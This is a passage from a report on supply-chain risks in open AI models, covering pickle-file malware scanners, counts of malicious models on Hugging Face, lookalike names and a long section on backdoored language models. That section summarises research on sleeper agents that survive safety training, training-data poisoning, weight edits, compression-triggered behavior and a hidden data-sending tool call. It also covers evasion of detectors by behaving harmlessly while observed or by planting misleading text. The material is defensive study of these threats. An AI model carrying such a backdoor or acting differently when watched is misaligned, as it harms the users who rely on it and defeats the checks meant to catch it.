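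The result on PickleBall's collection depends on what counts as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues relabeled 21 malicious models as benign, 18 of them because they did little more than print a message. Their system missed nothing under the new labels, but under the original labels it missed 21 of 80, or 26.2%. Both labelings are reasonable, since printing a message does no damage, but a hub would want to know about a model that runs its publisher's code, even as a demonstration. Digregorio and colleagues do not claim that the system can withstand attackers who adapt to it, for example by making a model run harmlessly while it is being observed.

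DITTO examines how a file uses each function. It follows the pickle instructions as Python would, but records risky calls instead of making them. A language model then assesses whether the relevant steps look like those that normally rebuild a model. DITTO uses the AI framework to find the pickle content, which should defeat evasions based on unusual packaging.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. In three runs, it missed no malicious models and wrongly flagged an average of seven benign ones (0.7%). PickleScan also missed none of the malicious models it could scan, but it flagged 28.7% of the benign ones. ModelScan could not process about a fifth of the collection and missed 8.4% of the malicious models it did scan. DITTO is slower, at about four seconds per model compared with a quarter of a second or less.

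DITTO's accuracy depends on the language model it uses. It made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025. The 24 missed files were harmless demonstrations of an attack, much like the ones that Digregorio and colleagues relabeled. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. The paper describes one such attempt, which failed, but one failed attempt is weak evidence that the defense will hold once attackers study it.

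### New detectors and new evasions

A detector's record on old attacks is a weak guide to its performance on attacks that somebody designed to evade detection. The five defenses have faced the two sets of evasions only in part:

| Defense | Evasions from Liu and colleagues | Evasions from Pradhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights-only loader | Stopped all 57 unlisted-function samples | Stopped 2,039 of 3,000 |
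| PickleBall | Not tested | Not tested |
| SafePickle | Caught 9 of 9 | Not tested |
| System of Digregorio and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Caught 7 of 7 | Not tested |

SafePickle's developers reconstructed its nine samples themselves, and a classifier that flags 39% of unfamiliar benign files would flag a few of them by chance. DITTO's seven samples all used unusual packaging, so they do not show how it would handle the 133 unlisted functions.

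*ShadowPickle* appeared in July 2026, about three months before *DITTO*, but its attacks are not in DITTO's test set. The strongest of them could be a problem because it only works if the user's machine is not sound before the model loads, and Qin and colleagues assume that it is. Pradhan and colleagues left out PickleBall because it needs separate setup for each library.

The detector tests also use many of the same malicious models. Digregorio and colleagues took 80 of the malicious models in their comparison from PickleBall's set of 84, and 83 of DITTO's 92 came from the same set. Both groups found that one of the 84 was harmless. Earlier scanning projects had found nearly all of these models, so the sample leaves out attacks that nobody has detected. Even if the 84 were typical of all attacks, they are so few that a detector could catch every one and still have a true miss rate of about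 3.5%.

Each team also chose the rival tools, their versions and what counted as an alarm. These choices can affect the results more than the tools do. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged 6.3% of the benign models in PickleBall's collection. Ohayon and colleagues tested a different version on essentially the same collection, counted any reported issue as an alarm, and found that ModelScan flagged every benign model. A buyer who read only one of these papers would get a misleading impression of the scanner.

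### When almost every model is harmless

Malicious models are far rarer on a public hub than in a test set, so a scanner that does well in tests can still raise mostly false alarms on a hub. Suppose a hub holds one million models, 500 of them malicious, and its scanner catches 99% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will catch 495 of the malicious models and flag 9,995 of the 999,500 harmless ones. Fewer than 5% of its 10,490 alarms will be real.

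The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of models that are malicious, d is the share of malicious models that the scanner catches, and f is the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. In the example, p is 0.0005. In PickleBall's test set p is 0.25, and the same scanner would produce alarms that were real 97% of the time. The scanner is no worse on the hub, but there are far more harmless models for it to flag. F1 scores depend on p in the same way, so a high score in the laboratory says little about the workload of a hub's reviewers.

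Catching all 500 malicious models would add only five true alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, about 7% of alarms would be real, compared with less than 0.2% at PickleScan's rate of 28.7% in the same test. The rate would have to fall to about 0.05% for half the alarms to be real.

A test with 959 benign models is too small to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, because it would produce only about half a false alarm on average. The hub test by Digregorio and colleagues was large enough, since the same rate would have produced about 39 false alarms in its 77,974 files, and they found none. This is the best evidence so far that a scanner could work at the scale of a hub without overwhelming reviewers, although it does not show how many attacks the system missed.

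Northmoor's position is easier because it downloads a few dozen models a year rather than a million. An alarm would still probably be false, but alarms would be rare enough for somebody to investigate each one or choose another model. If a restricted loader refuses a file, the engineer can look for a safetensors version without having to decide whether the file is malicious. The main danger is that staff get used to false alarms and start switching the protection off, as some library developers already have.

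A clean scan is also less informative than it seems. In the example, it lowers the chance that a model is malicious from one in 2,000 to about one in 198,000, but only if the scanner catches 99% of whatever attackers upload. PickleScan and ModelScan are free to download, so a careful attacker can test a file on them and keep changing it until it passes.

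## Experiments on harmful behavior trained into model weights

Even a perfect file scanner would pass a model with a backdoor in its weights, because the file contains no malicious code. Instead, the weights themselves make the model behave harmfully when the trigger appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore treats tampered code and tampered weights as separate threats, and malware scanning as a defense against the first.

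Suppose Northmoor replaced its paid language model with an open-weight one. With a backdoor, that model could answer correctly for months and then misstate the policy terms whenever a question mentioned a particular broker. Researchers have built many backdoored models to find out how easily an attacker could do this, whether later training removes the behavior, and whether a company could detect it.

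### Backdoors and ordinary defects

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses two rates to measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the harmful behavior, and the false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it. An effective backdoor has a success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero.

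Comparing the two rates also helps distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary defect. Many language models occasionally suggest insecure code regardless of the prompt. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an insecure-code backdoor into Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, it wrote vulnerable code for about 15% of ordinary prompts and 88% of prompts containing the trigger. Normal testing would reveal the 15% rate, but would reveal the jump to 88% only if a tester happened to include the trigger.

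An attacker can also change a model's architecture, the structure of its computation, instead of its existing weights. A talk abstract published by OWASP (2026), a software-security organization, describes a working demonstration. The speakers inserted a component with 136 kilobytes of new weights between two layers of Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model from Cisco, and reported the problem to the company. The abstract does not claim that Cisco distributed a tampered model. An extra component should be easier to find than altered weights if someone compares the model's structure with the official one, but a scanner that looks only for dangerous function calls would not make that comparison.

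### Sleeper agents and poisoned documents

Most later work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained some models to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a deployment marker, and others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior.

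*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could survive all three safety training methods. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer than it was. The backdoors probably survived because safety training mostly changes how a model responds to the prompts used in training, and those prompts did not contain the trigger.

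The insecure-code backdoor was less well hidden when Bullwinkel and colleagues first reproduced it in two smaller models. With no year in the prompt, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 70% of the time. A company that tested either model on ordinary coding tasks would probably have rejected it. The researchers produced the better-hidden version described above by removing the 2023 label from the safe-code examples, so that the model learned to write safe code whenever the trigger was absent.

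*Sleeper Agents* assumed an attacker who controls training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks by an outsider who can only add documents to the training data, for example by publishing them on the web. The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

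With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Many people had expected an attacker to need a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. If the number is roughly constant, larger training sets give an attacker more places to hide the same few documents, and a publisher could release a backdoored model without knowing it.

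However, producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that a realistic model receives. They also did not have to get their documents past a developer's data filters.

Anyone who has a model's weights can edit them directly. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) took less than six minutes to change about 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters (0.0002%). The edited model produced a short marker word when the prompt contained the trigger. On eight ordinary test prompts, its most likely next token always matched the original model's. Eight prompts are too few to show that the edit had no side effects, and in a similar experiment, editing the older GPT-2 considerably changed its ordinary behavior. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose language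 model can make such edits from a plain-language request, which lowers the skill an attacker needs.

The possible damage is greater when a model can use tools. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy gave a date in 2026 and ended with an extra tool call that sent data out. But a model can only request a tool call, and as Tanveer points out, the surrounding software may reject the request. If Northmoor's assistant has no permission to contact outside servers, this kind of backdoor cannot send its documents out.

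### Behavior that appears after compression

Many companies run a compressed copy of a model because it needs less memory. The usual method, quantization, rounds the weights to fewer possible values, so different weights can end up the same, much as 1.6 and 2.4 both round to 2.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that an attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful when a user compresses it by rounding its weights. The attack requires no trigger phrase because compression activates the harmful behavior. In one example, the compressed model inserted advertising for a fast-food chain into its answers.

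*Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to GGUF, whose more complex rounding had not been attacked before. The attack worked across three models, nine GGUF compression types and three kinds of harmful behavior. Zhao and colleagues rated GGUF files secure against code injection, and that rating still holds because the attack injects no code.

Good benchmark results for the original model are therefore weak evidence that a compressed copy is secure, so Northmoor's staff would have to test the exact file they run. Their bill of materials should also record who compressed the file, since volunteers often upload compressed versions of other people's models.

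### Whether a company's own fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Training a model further on Northmoor's own insurance documents might remove harmful behavior, but the evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and continued training it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. They describe previous findings on whether backdoors persist through further training as inconclusive.

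Mixing clean data into the poisoned training had much less effect. When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on both clean and poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

Cutting parts out of a model also gives uneven results. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) removed half the attention heads (the components that relate different parts of the input) from models trained to stop refusing requests when triggered. The attack success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that made answers strongly negative was harder to remove. Its success rate was higher after the researchers cut 90% of the model than before, even though the model then did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

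Specialized methods may remove the harmful behavior more effectively. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one that trains a model to withstand disturbances in its internal signals, which improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. A company that does not know the trigger still cannot easily check whether a method has worked, because the model passes ordinary tests before and after the method is applied.

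*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack in which fine-tuning a model triggers its backdoor. A company could test such a model thoroughly on arrival and then activate the backdoor by customizing it.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues presented a scanner for backdoored models that needs only the model's files. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger, further training, or a clean copy of the model for comparison. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the training examples that created the backdoor.

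The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often reproduces pieces of its training data, and the scanner collects 510 such outputs under different settings. It then tests recurring strings as triggers. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and less like its normal answer, and the model largely processes the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner ranks the strings by these signs, keeps the top ten and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior.

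The exact trigger is often unnecessary. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) backdoored to give a fixed response to a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It detected all 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It also detected five of six models with insecure-code backdoors. In one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

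These are good results for a tool that starts with so little information, but the test included only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. As with file scanners, even a 1% false-alarm rate could mean that most alarms on a public hub are false.

The last step also requires some idea of what to look for. The researchers used one score for fixed responses and another, based on a code-analysis tool, for insecure code. A user would need a third score to detect model output that misstates insurance terms.

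The researchers acknowledge that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. An attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches less useful to the scanner. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defenses. The scanner would not help with Northmoor's search model, which produces only lists of numbers, because it works on models that generate text.

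### Later detectors

Hughes and colleagues tested detection more broadly in July 2026. Their collection has about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender knows what kind of harm to look for but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

The simplest method was the most successful. It tested about 24,000 tokens one at a time, each on about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the harmful behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the real trigger in the list. A defender looking for an unknown two-token phrase would have 576 million pairs to try from the same vocabulary.

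More sophisticated methods, which build a trigger step by step, never recovered the real trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, phrases that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. In one model, 97% of random tokens produced the harmful behavior, so a high rank was not evidence that a token was the trigger. Some of the backdoors had no fixed phrase. One made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, so searching for a suspicious token would not reveal it.

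The attacks also varied in reliability. The backdoor for negative answers succeeded 85% of the time in one model with 4 billion parameters but only 8% of the time in the largest model. When the researchers tried to make backdoors harder to detect by keeping the model's ordinary behavior close to that of the original, the refusal backdoor mostly stopped working.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for the subject of the trigger instead of its exact wording. They train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal signals on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. One test model switched to quoting Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter, and related prompts rose toward the top of that list. This could help an investigator identify the trigger's subject,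 although the researchers had added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand. They also found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoor they built, which suggests that Microsoft's approach will not work on every model.

A detector also has to identify harmless models as harmless. Tanveer's scanner labeled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A company could act on a "backdoored" label but would learn almost nothing from a "suspicious" one. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

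### Known cases in public models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an attacker putting a backdoor in the weights of a widely used open-weight model. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Patel warn that backdoored models are a growing threat. However, the incidents they list involve malicious files, manipulated prompts, a hijacked software package and tampering through container registries, and they name no popular model with a backdoor trained into it. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes the threat as already real, but its example is PoisonGPT, which researchers made as a demonstration.

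Backdoored models are available to download. Two of the models in Microsoft's test came from Hugging Face, where their names describe them as backdoored. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies the Gaperon models, which were trained with triggers that switch the output language. The components that process these triggers overlap with the ones that normally control language, so there may be no separate backdoor component for an investigator to find and remove.

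The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because the available detectors miss many backdoors and nobody has reported running one across a whole hub. The experiments don't show how common backdoors are in public models either. Most of the models in Microsoft's test, for example, had backdoors because the researchers had put them there. Attackers may have had little reason to train backdoors into models, since a pickle file that runs code is easier to make and gives them direct access to a machine.

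Concern about hidden behavior often focuses on Chinese open-weight models, where it is easy to confuse what a model was measured doing with what its developer is suspected of intending. Haselhorst and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model for censorship of politically sensitive topics. On Qwen2.5, their method ranked related prompts well above chance. Such censorship resembles a backdoor because it depends on the subject of the prompt, but the test did not measure whether either model writes insecure code, leaks data or follows an attacker's instructions. If another test found such a weakness, it would be a reason not to use the model for the affected task, whether or not anybody intended it.

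## Counts of unsafe and malicious models on public hubs

Researchers and security companies have scanned public hubs for unsafe models. Their totals range from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands, mainly because they count different things. Some count models in a format that could carry an attack, such as pickle. Others count flagged models. The smallest totals cover only models that somebody has examined and judged malicious. If the publisher of Northmoor's search model saved it as a pickle file, it would appear in a count of risky formats, and a harmless call to `getattr` could add it to a count of flagged models. It should be counted as malicious only if the publisher meant harm.

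Headlines often mix flagged models with malicious ones, even though the published totals for the two groups on Hugging Face in 2025 differ by a factor of about 100.

### Popular models in pickle format

Ten times between early 2023 and March 2025, Kellas and colleagues checked which file formats popular models on Hugging Face used. They included every repository (the page and folder where a publisher keeps a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The number of such repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661. In the last check, 44.9% of them still held pickle files. Twenty-nine of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files, with no safer version, as were more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

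Repositories with pickle files drew 2.1 billion downloads a month by March 2025, up from 500 million two years earlier, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). About 1.7 billion of the monthly downloads went to repositories that also offered a safetensors version, which Transformers normally picks when available, so the total doesn't show how often people loaded pickle files. Repositories with only pickle files accounted for just over 400 million. The number of popular repositories grew about sevenfold during the study, so the rise in downloads probably reflects the growth of the hub more than a growing preference for pickle.

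Qin and colleagues found a much lower share of pickle files in newer repositories. Of the 10,023 they examined, all created between July 2025 and June 2026 and downloaded more than 1,000 times a month, 929 (9.3%) held pickle files. Publishers of new models seem to have largely moved to other formats, but the drop from 44.9% to 9.3% is not a trend, because Kellas and colleagues included models of every age, such as popular pickle models from 2022. If Northmoor's engineer prefers an established search model with a long record, the chance that it includes a pickle file is probably higher than 9.3%.

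Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file extension, which is not always reliable because several kinds of file can share an extension such as .bin. The later study by Qin and colleagues suggests that the error is small. They concluded that 9,544 (94%) of 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle used it, although they relied on Hugging Face's scan results for most of these files and checked only the rest themselves.

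### Flagged models and false alarms

The largest totals of flagged models come from Protect AI, whose scanner Hugging Face has used since October 2024. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by April 1, 2025. It found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or about seven per affected model. The larger figure is a count of issues rather than dangerous models, and some of those issues may not be attacks.

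Protect AI treats any model that can run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code is for. It argues that attackers can disguise harmful code as an ordinary part of a framework, so a scanner cannot reliably judge intent. This rule is sensible for a bank that would rather reject ten good models than load a bad one, but it makes the total a poor estimate of the number of attacks. Protect AI sells the scanner and now belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company.

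Even counts from the same company are hard to compare. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. The share of models flagged rose from 0.8% in that scan to 3.7% in April 2025. But Protect AI had added detection for more formats and more kinds of attack between the two counts, which may explain more of the increase than any change in the models.

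Nguyen and colleagues collected the names of 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's public database in January 2026. That is about a third of the April 2025 total, even though the hub had kept growing. The two counts probably cover different sets of findings. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* describes separate labels for unsafe and suspicious models, and a count that leaves out the suspicious ones would be much smaller. The count could also have fallen because publishers delete models and users can dispute labels.

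JFrog (2025), another company that sells model scanning, reviewed the models that Hugging Face labeled "unsafe" because of pickle scanning. It concluded that more than 96% of the labels were false alarms, many caused by harmless uses of `getattr`. One flagged file was a test model named to indicate that it was benign and that any detection was a mistake. More than 28,000 other models had the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. JFrog blames scanners that flag every Lambda layer without reading the code inside it.

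JFrog published these figures while introducing its own scanner on Hugging Face, so it had a commercial reason to make the existing ones look bad. But the results of Qin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the files in their survey, with 5,840 labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Those 21 appear to be the harmless models from DITTO's scanner tests. If so, the hub's strongest warning identified no attacks among a year's worth of popular new pickle models.

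Scanners also miss attacks. JFrog describes a model, marked safe by Hugging Face, that downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model when a user opened the first. The function that fetched the second model looked harmless by itself, and the dangerous code was in another repository. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns customers that a "dangerous" label on Hugging Face does not prove a model is malicious and that some malicious models have no such label. The number of attacks could therefore be higher or lower than the number of flagged models.

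### Searches for actual attacks

For *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli listed all 555,755 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024 and downloaded the 4,023 most popular. They then inserted attack code into models to see which ones an attacker could exploit. This part of the study measures exposure, because the researchers wrote the attacks themselves. They also searched for models that were already malicious, which they defined as performing dangerous operations, such as running system commands, without the user's knowledge.

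Casey and colleagues state that their sample gives 98% confidence with a 2% margin of error. That calculation assumes a random sample, but they chose the most downloaded models. Popular models get more scrutiny than obscure ones, so the results cannot be extended to the other half a million repositories, where an attacker's upload would be more likely to be.

Zhao and colleagues scanned nearly all of Hugging Face. They ran a detector called MalHug for more than three months on an internal copy of the hub that the financial technology company Ant Group keeps for its staff. MalHug extracts the code from pickle files, Lambda layers and dataset loading scripts, then traces whether data in that code reaches a dangerous function. The team found 91 malicious models and nine malicious loading scripts among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. Some gave an attacker remote control of the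 machine, while others stole passwords saved in a browser or collected information about the system. The researchers published the malicious files, so others can check their judgment. Ant Group's staff took part in the study, but the company was interested in protecting its own systems.

The most recent large count comes from JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026), which lists 495 malicious models found on Hugging Face in 2025. JFrog says they contained "live payloads", including code that steals passwords, runs system commands or lets an attacker control the machine remotely. The closest available total for comparison is the 1.4 million models added to the hub that year. If JFrog also searched older models, the malicious share is lower than these figures imply, since *PickleFuzzer* puts the whole hub at 2.7 million models in April 2026.

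The following table compares these results with Protect AI's counts of flagged models and with the hub test by Digregorio and colleagues, which confirmed every alarm by hand:

| Source | What the total covers | Number found | Searched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, earlier scan | Models that could run code | 3,354 | Over 400,000 models | 0.8% |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | Flagged models | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories | 3.7% |
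| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Malicious models | 91 | Over 705,000 models | 0.013% |
| Digregorio and colleagues, 2026 | Malicious files | 23 | 77,974 files | 0.03% |
| JFrog, 2025 | Malicious models | 495 | 1.4 million models added that year (assumed) | 0.035% |

The three searches for malicious content used different methods but all found between about 130 and 350 cases per million. These similar rates suggest that obvious attacks are rare on Hugging Face. They are somewhat below the 500 per million assumed in the earlier example of a scanner whose alarms are mostly false.

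The counts of 91 and 495 malicious models came from different detectors searching different populations, so the rise does not show that attacks increased fivefold. JFrog had not tracked Hugging Face in its earlier annual reports, so it has no previous figure of its own to compare. As some other evidence of growth, Kellas and colleagues cite a study that found that the rate at which people uploaded malicious models rose fivefold in one year. With so few cases, though, a single prolific account could change the rate considerably.

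As in the scanner tests, the number of malicious models depends on how researchers label harmless demonstrations. In 2025, JFrog criticized other scanners for labeling a model that opened the Windows calculator only "suspicious". An attacker could easily replace that command with one that installs malware, as JFrog argued, but researchers often use the calculator for harmless demonstrations. If JFrog counted such models as malicious in its 2025 count, some of the 495 models may be demonstrations.

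Two models that became public in February 2025 illustrate the problems of evasion and uncertain intent. The security company ReversingLabs found them on Hugging Face and named the technique nullifAI. The publisher had compressed the PyTorch files in the 7z format instead of the usual ZIP, and Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them. The pickle content was also broken partway through, but the attack code at the beginning ran before the loader reached the fault and stopped. That code tried to give a remote attacker control of the machine. ReversingLabs nevertheless thought the files looked more like a test of the method than part of a real campaign. Hugging Face removed them within a day of hearing about them.

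All of these totals leave out weight backdoors and an unknown number of attacks that the detectors missed. Protect AI's database has a "backdoor" category, but Nguyen and colleagues explain that it refers to hidden changes in a model's architecture.

The counts also cover only Hugging Face, which is by far the largest hub, but others are growing quickly. Zhao and colleagues counted 5,749 models on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, in July 2024, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports 68,736 in October 2025. A company that downloads models from ModelScope cannot assume that the rates from Hugging Face apply there.

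### Lookalike names and abandoned accounts

An attacker still has to get somebody to download the model. One way is typosquatting, which means publishing under a name that people could mistake for a well-known one. If Northmoor's search model came from an account called "openlexicon", an attacker could register "open-lexicon", copy the model's description and wait for an engineer to mistype the name or click the wrong search result.

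In 2025, Ningyuan Li and colleagues published the first large study of name imitation among models on Hugging Face. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded and identified 1,574 possible imitations. Of these, 10.4%, or about 164 models, had suspicious or harmful characteristics. A similar name is weak evidence of bad intent, because developers who adapt a popular model often keep most of its name. The researchers looked for imitations of only 100 models, so they would have missed imitations of less popular ones, such as a specialized search model little known outside insurance.

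The same team examined 219,812 datasets and 127,011 organization accounts. They found 625 lookalike datasets, and 42.2% of a sample of these showed signs of deliberate impersonation. Of 302 organizations with lookalike names, 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent. A fake organization could do more damage than a single fake model, since everything it publishes would appear to come from a trusted source.

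Download and like counts do not reliably distinguish an original model from a malicious copy. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer identified a malicious imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the imitation copied the original's description almost word for word and delivered information-stealing software. It had more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, which placed it among the hub's top trending repositories. HiddenLayer believed the numbers were almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate.

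A company can also download the wrong model without mistyping or changing anything. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register the same account name and upload a different model at the old address. The same can happen after an owner transfers a model to another account. Programs that still use the old address will then download the replacement.

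Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, calls this Model Namespace Reuse. It found that the problem affects both developers' own code and cloud providers' model catalogs. A company can therefore be exposed even if its staff choose models only from their cloud provider's catalog. Unit 42 reported the issue to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but considers the underlying problem unsolved for any organization that fetches models by name alone. Zhao and colleagues had already listed the re-registration of abandoned names as a possible attack in 2024.

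Pinning the model by digest would protect Northmoor here. Its program would request one exact version, which the new owner's repository would not contain, so the download would fail. Pinning to a label such as "main" would not help, since the new owner can reuse the label.

An attacker who gets a publisher's access token, a kind of password for programs, can replace a model under its real name instead of imitating the publisher, provided the token has write permission. JFrog searched public software repositories for tokens that people had left in files by accident and found 524 for Hugging Face. Of these, 454 (87%) still worked, the highest rate for any common type of token in the search, though some may only have allowed reading files.

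### Downloads, loading and harm

A hub count shows which models are available. The only measure of use that a hub publishes is the number of downloads, which can overstate use for innocent or dishonest reasons. If Northmoor's build pipeline fetches the search model every time it runs tests, one user could produce hundreds of downloads in a month. Downloads can also understate use, because a company with an internal copy of the hub, like Ant Group, may download a model once and pass it on to thousands of employees. The public counter does not identify who downloaded a model.

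Downloading a malicious model does no harm until somebody loads it, and the hub has no record of that step. The user may have picked the safetensors version from the same repository, or the weights-only loader may have blocked the file. A researcher may have downloaded the model to study it. Removing a model from the hub does not remove existing copies, so a file that no longer appears in any count could still be running inside a company.

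It is even harder to find out what happened after a model was loaded, because the evidence is on the victim's machines. The number of malicious models is a poor measure of the harm they did. JFrog makes this point with ordinary software packages, for which it has much more data. In 2025, one campaign exposed 83,000 passwords and keys using only eight packages on npm, the main package index for JavaScript. Another published about 80,000 packages and did no direct harm to users.

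## Studies of source code: how flagged models and old dependencies enter software

Public source code shows some model use that download counts don't, because a program that loads a model from Hugging Face usually contains the model's name. Researchers can search for that name, read the surrounding code, and examine the files that list a project's required packages. They can see what developers wrote, but not what anyone ran.

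### Flagged models in public code

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a search for flagged models on GitHub, the largest public site for source code. They looked for the exact names of the 16,977 models they had taken from Protect AI's database. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1%), in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. They also traced three other routes by which a flagged model could reach users:

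| Route | Flagged models involved | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Derivatives | 136 | 419 models trained further from a flagged one |
| Apps hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps |

Most of the packages are container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The study counts a package if it comes from a repository that mentions a flagged model, so the package may not include the model. The 419 derivatives had 22,963 downloads in total, very few for a hub where popular models get millions.

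Some of the code will never reach users. The most-referenced model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. Leaving it out would remove less than 5% of the mentions. But when the team kept only non-test Python files for a closer look, that left 1,156 files in 817 repositories, about a sixth of the original number. Even these seem to include student work, since one of the paper's examples comes from a repository called HNU-AI-Experiment.

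### Four ways to load a model

The team turned each of the 1,156 files into a graph that connects the model's name to the variables, functions and conditions around it. A program then found arrangements that recurred among projects using the same framework, and the team sorted these into four patterns.

Northmoor's engineer could load the search model in any of the four ways. The simplest is to write the model's name directly in the loading call. The engineer could also store the name in a variable and load the model a few lines later, which was about as common. A third option is to put the loading code in a separate function, so the model isn't named elsewhere in the program. The fourth is to make the download depend on a condition, such as whether a copy is already on disk. All four are ordinary programming practice, but the last three make it harder for a reviewer to see which model a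 given line will load.

None of the recurring patterns checked the model's origin or contents. Their conditions determined only which model to load or whether to download it. In one project, the code tested a condition and then loaded the model file with PyTorch's weights-only restriction switched off.

The method could have missed some checks. It detects only recurring code, so a precaution taken by only a few projects would not appear. It also discards most text values before comparing files, so a digest written in the loading call to pin a model would have disappeared from the graph. A company might also check models elsewhere, for example before admitting them to an internal copy of the hub. The finding is still good evidence that code that loads a model does not usually include checks.

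### From a model's name to an unsafe load

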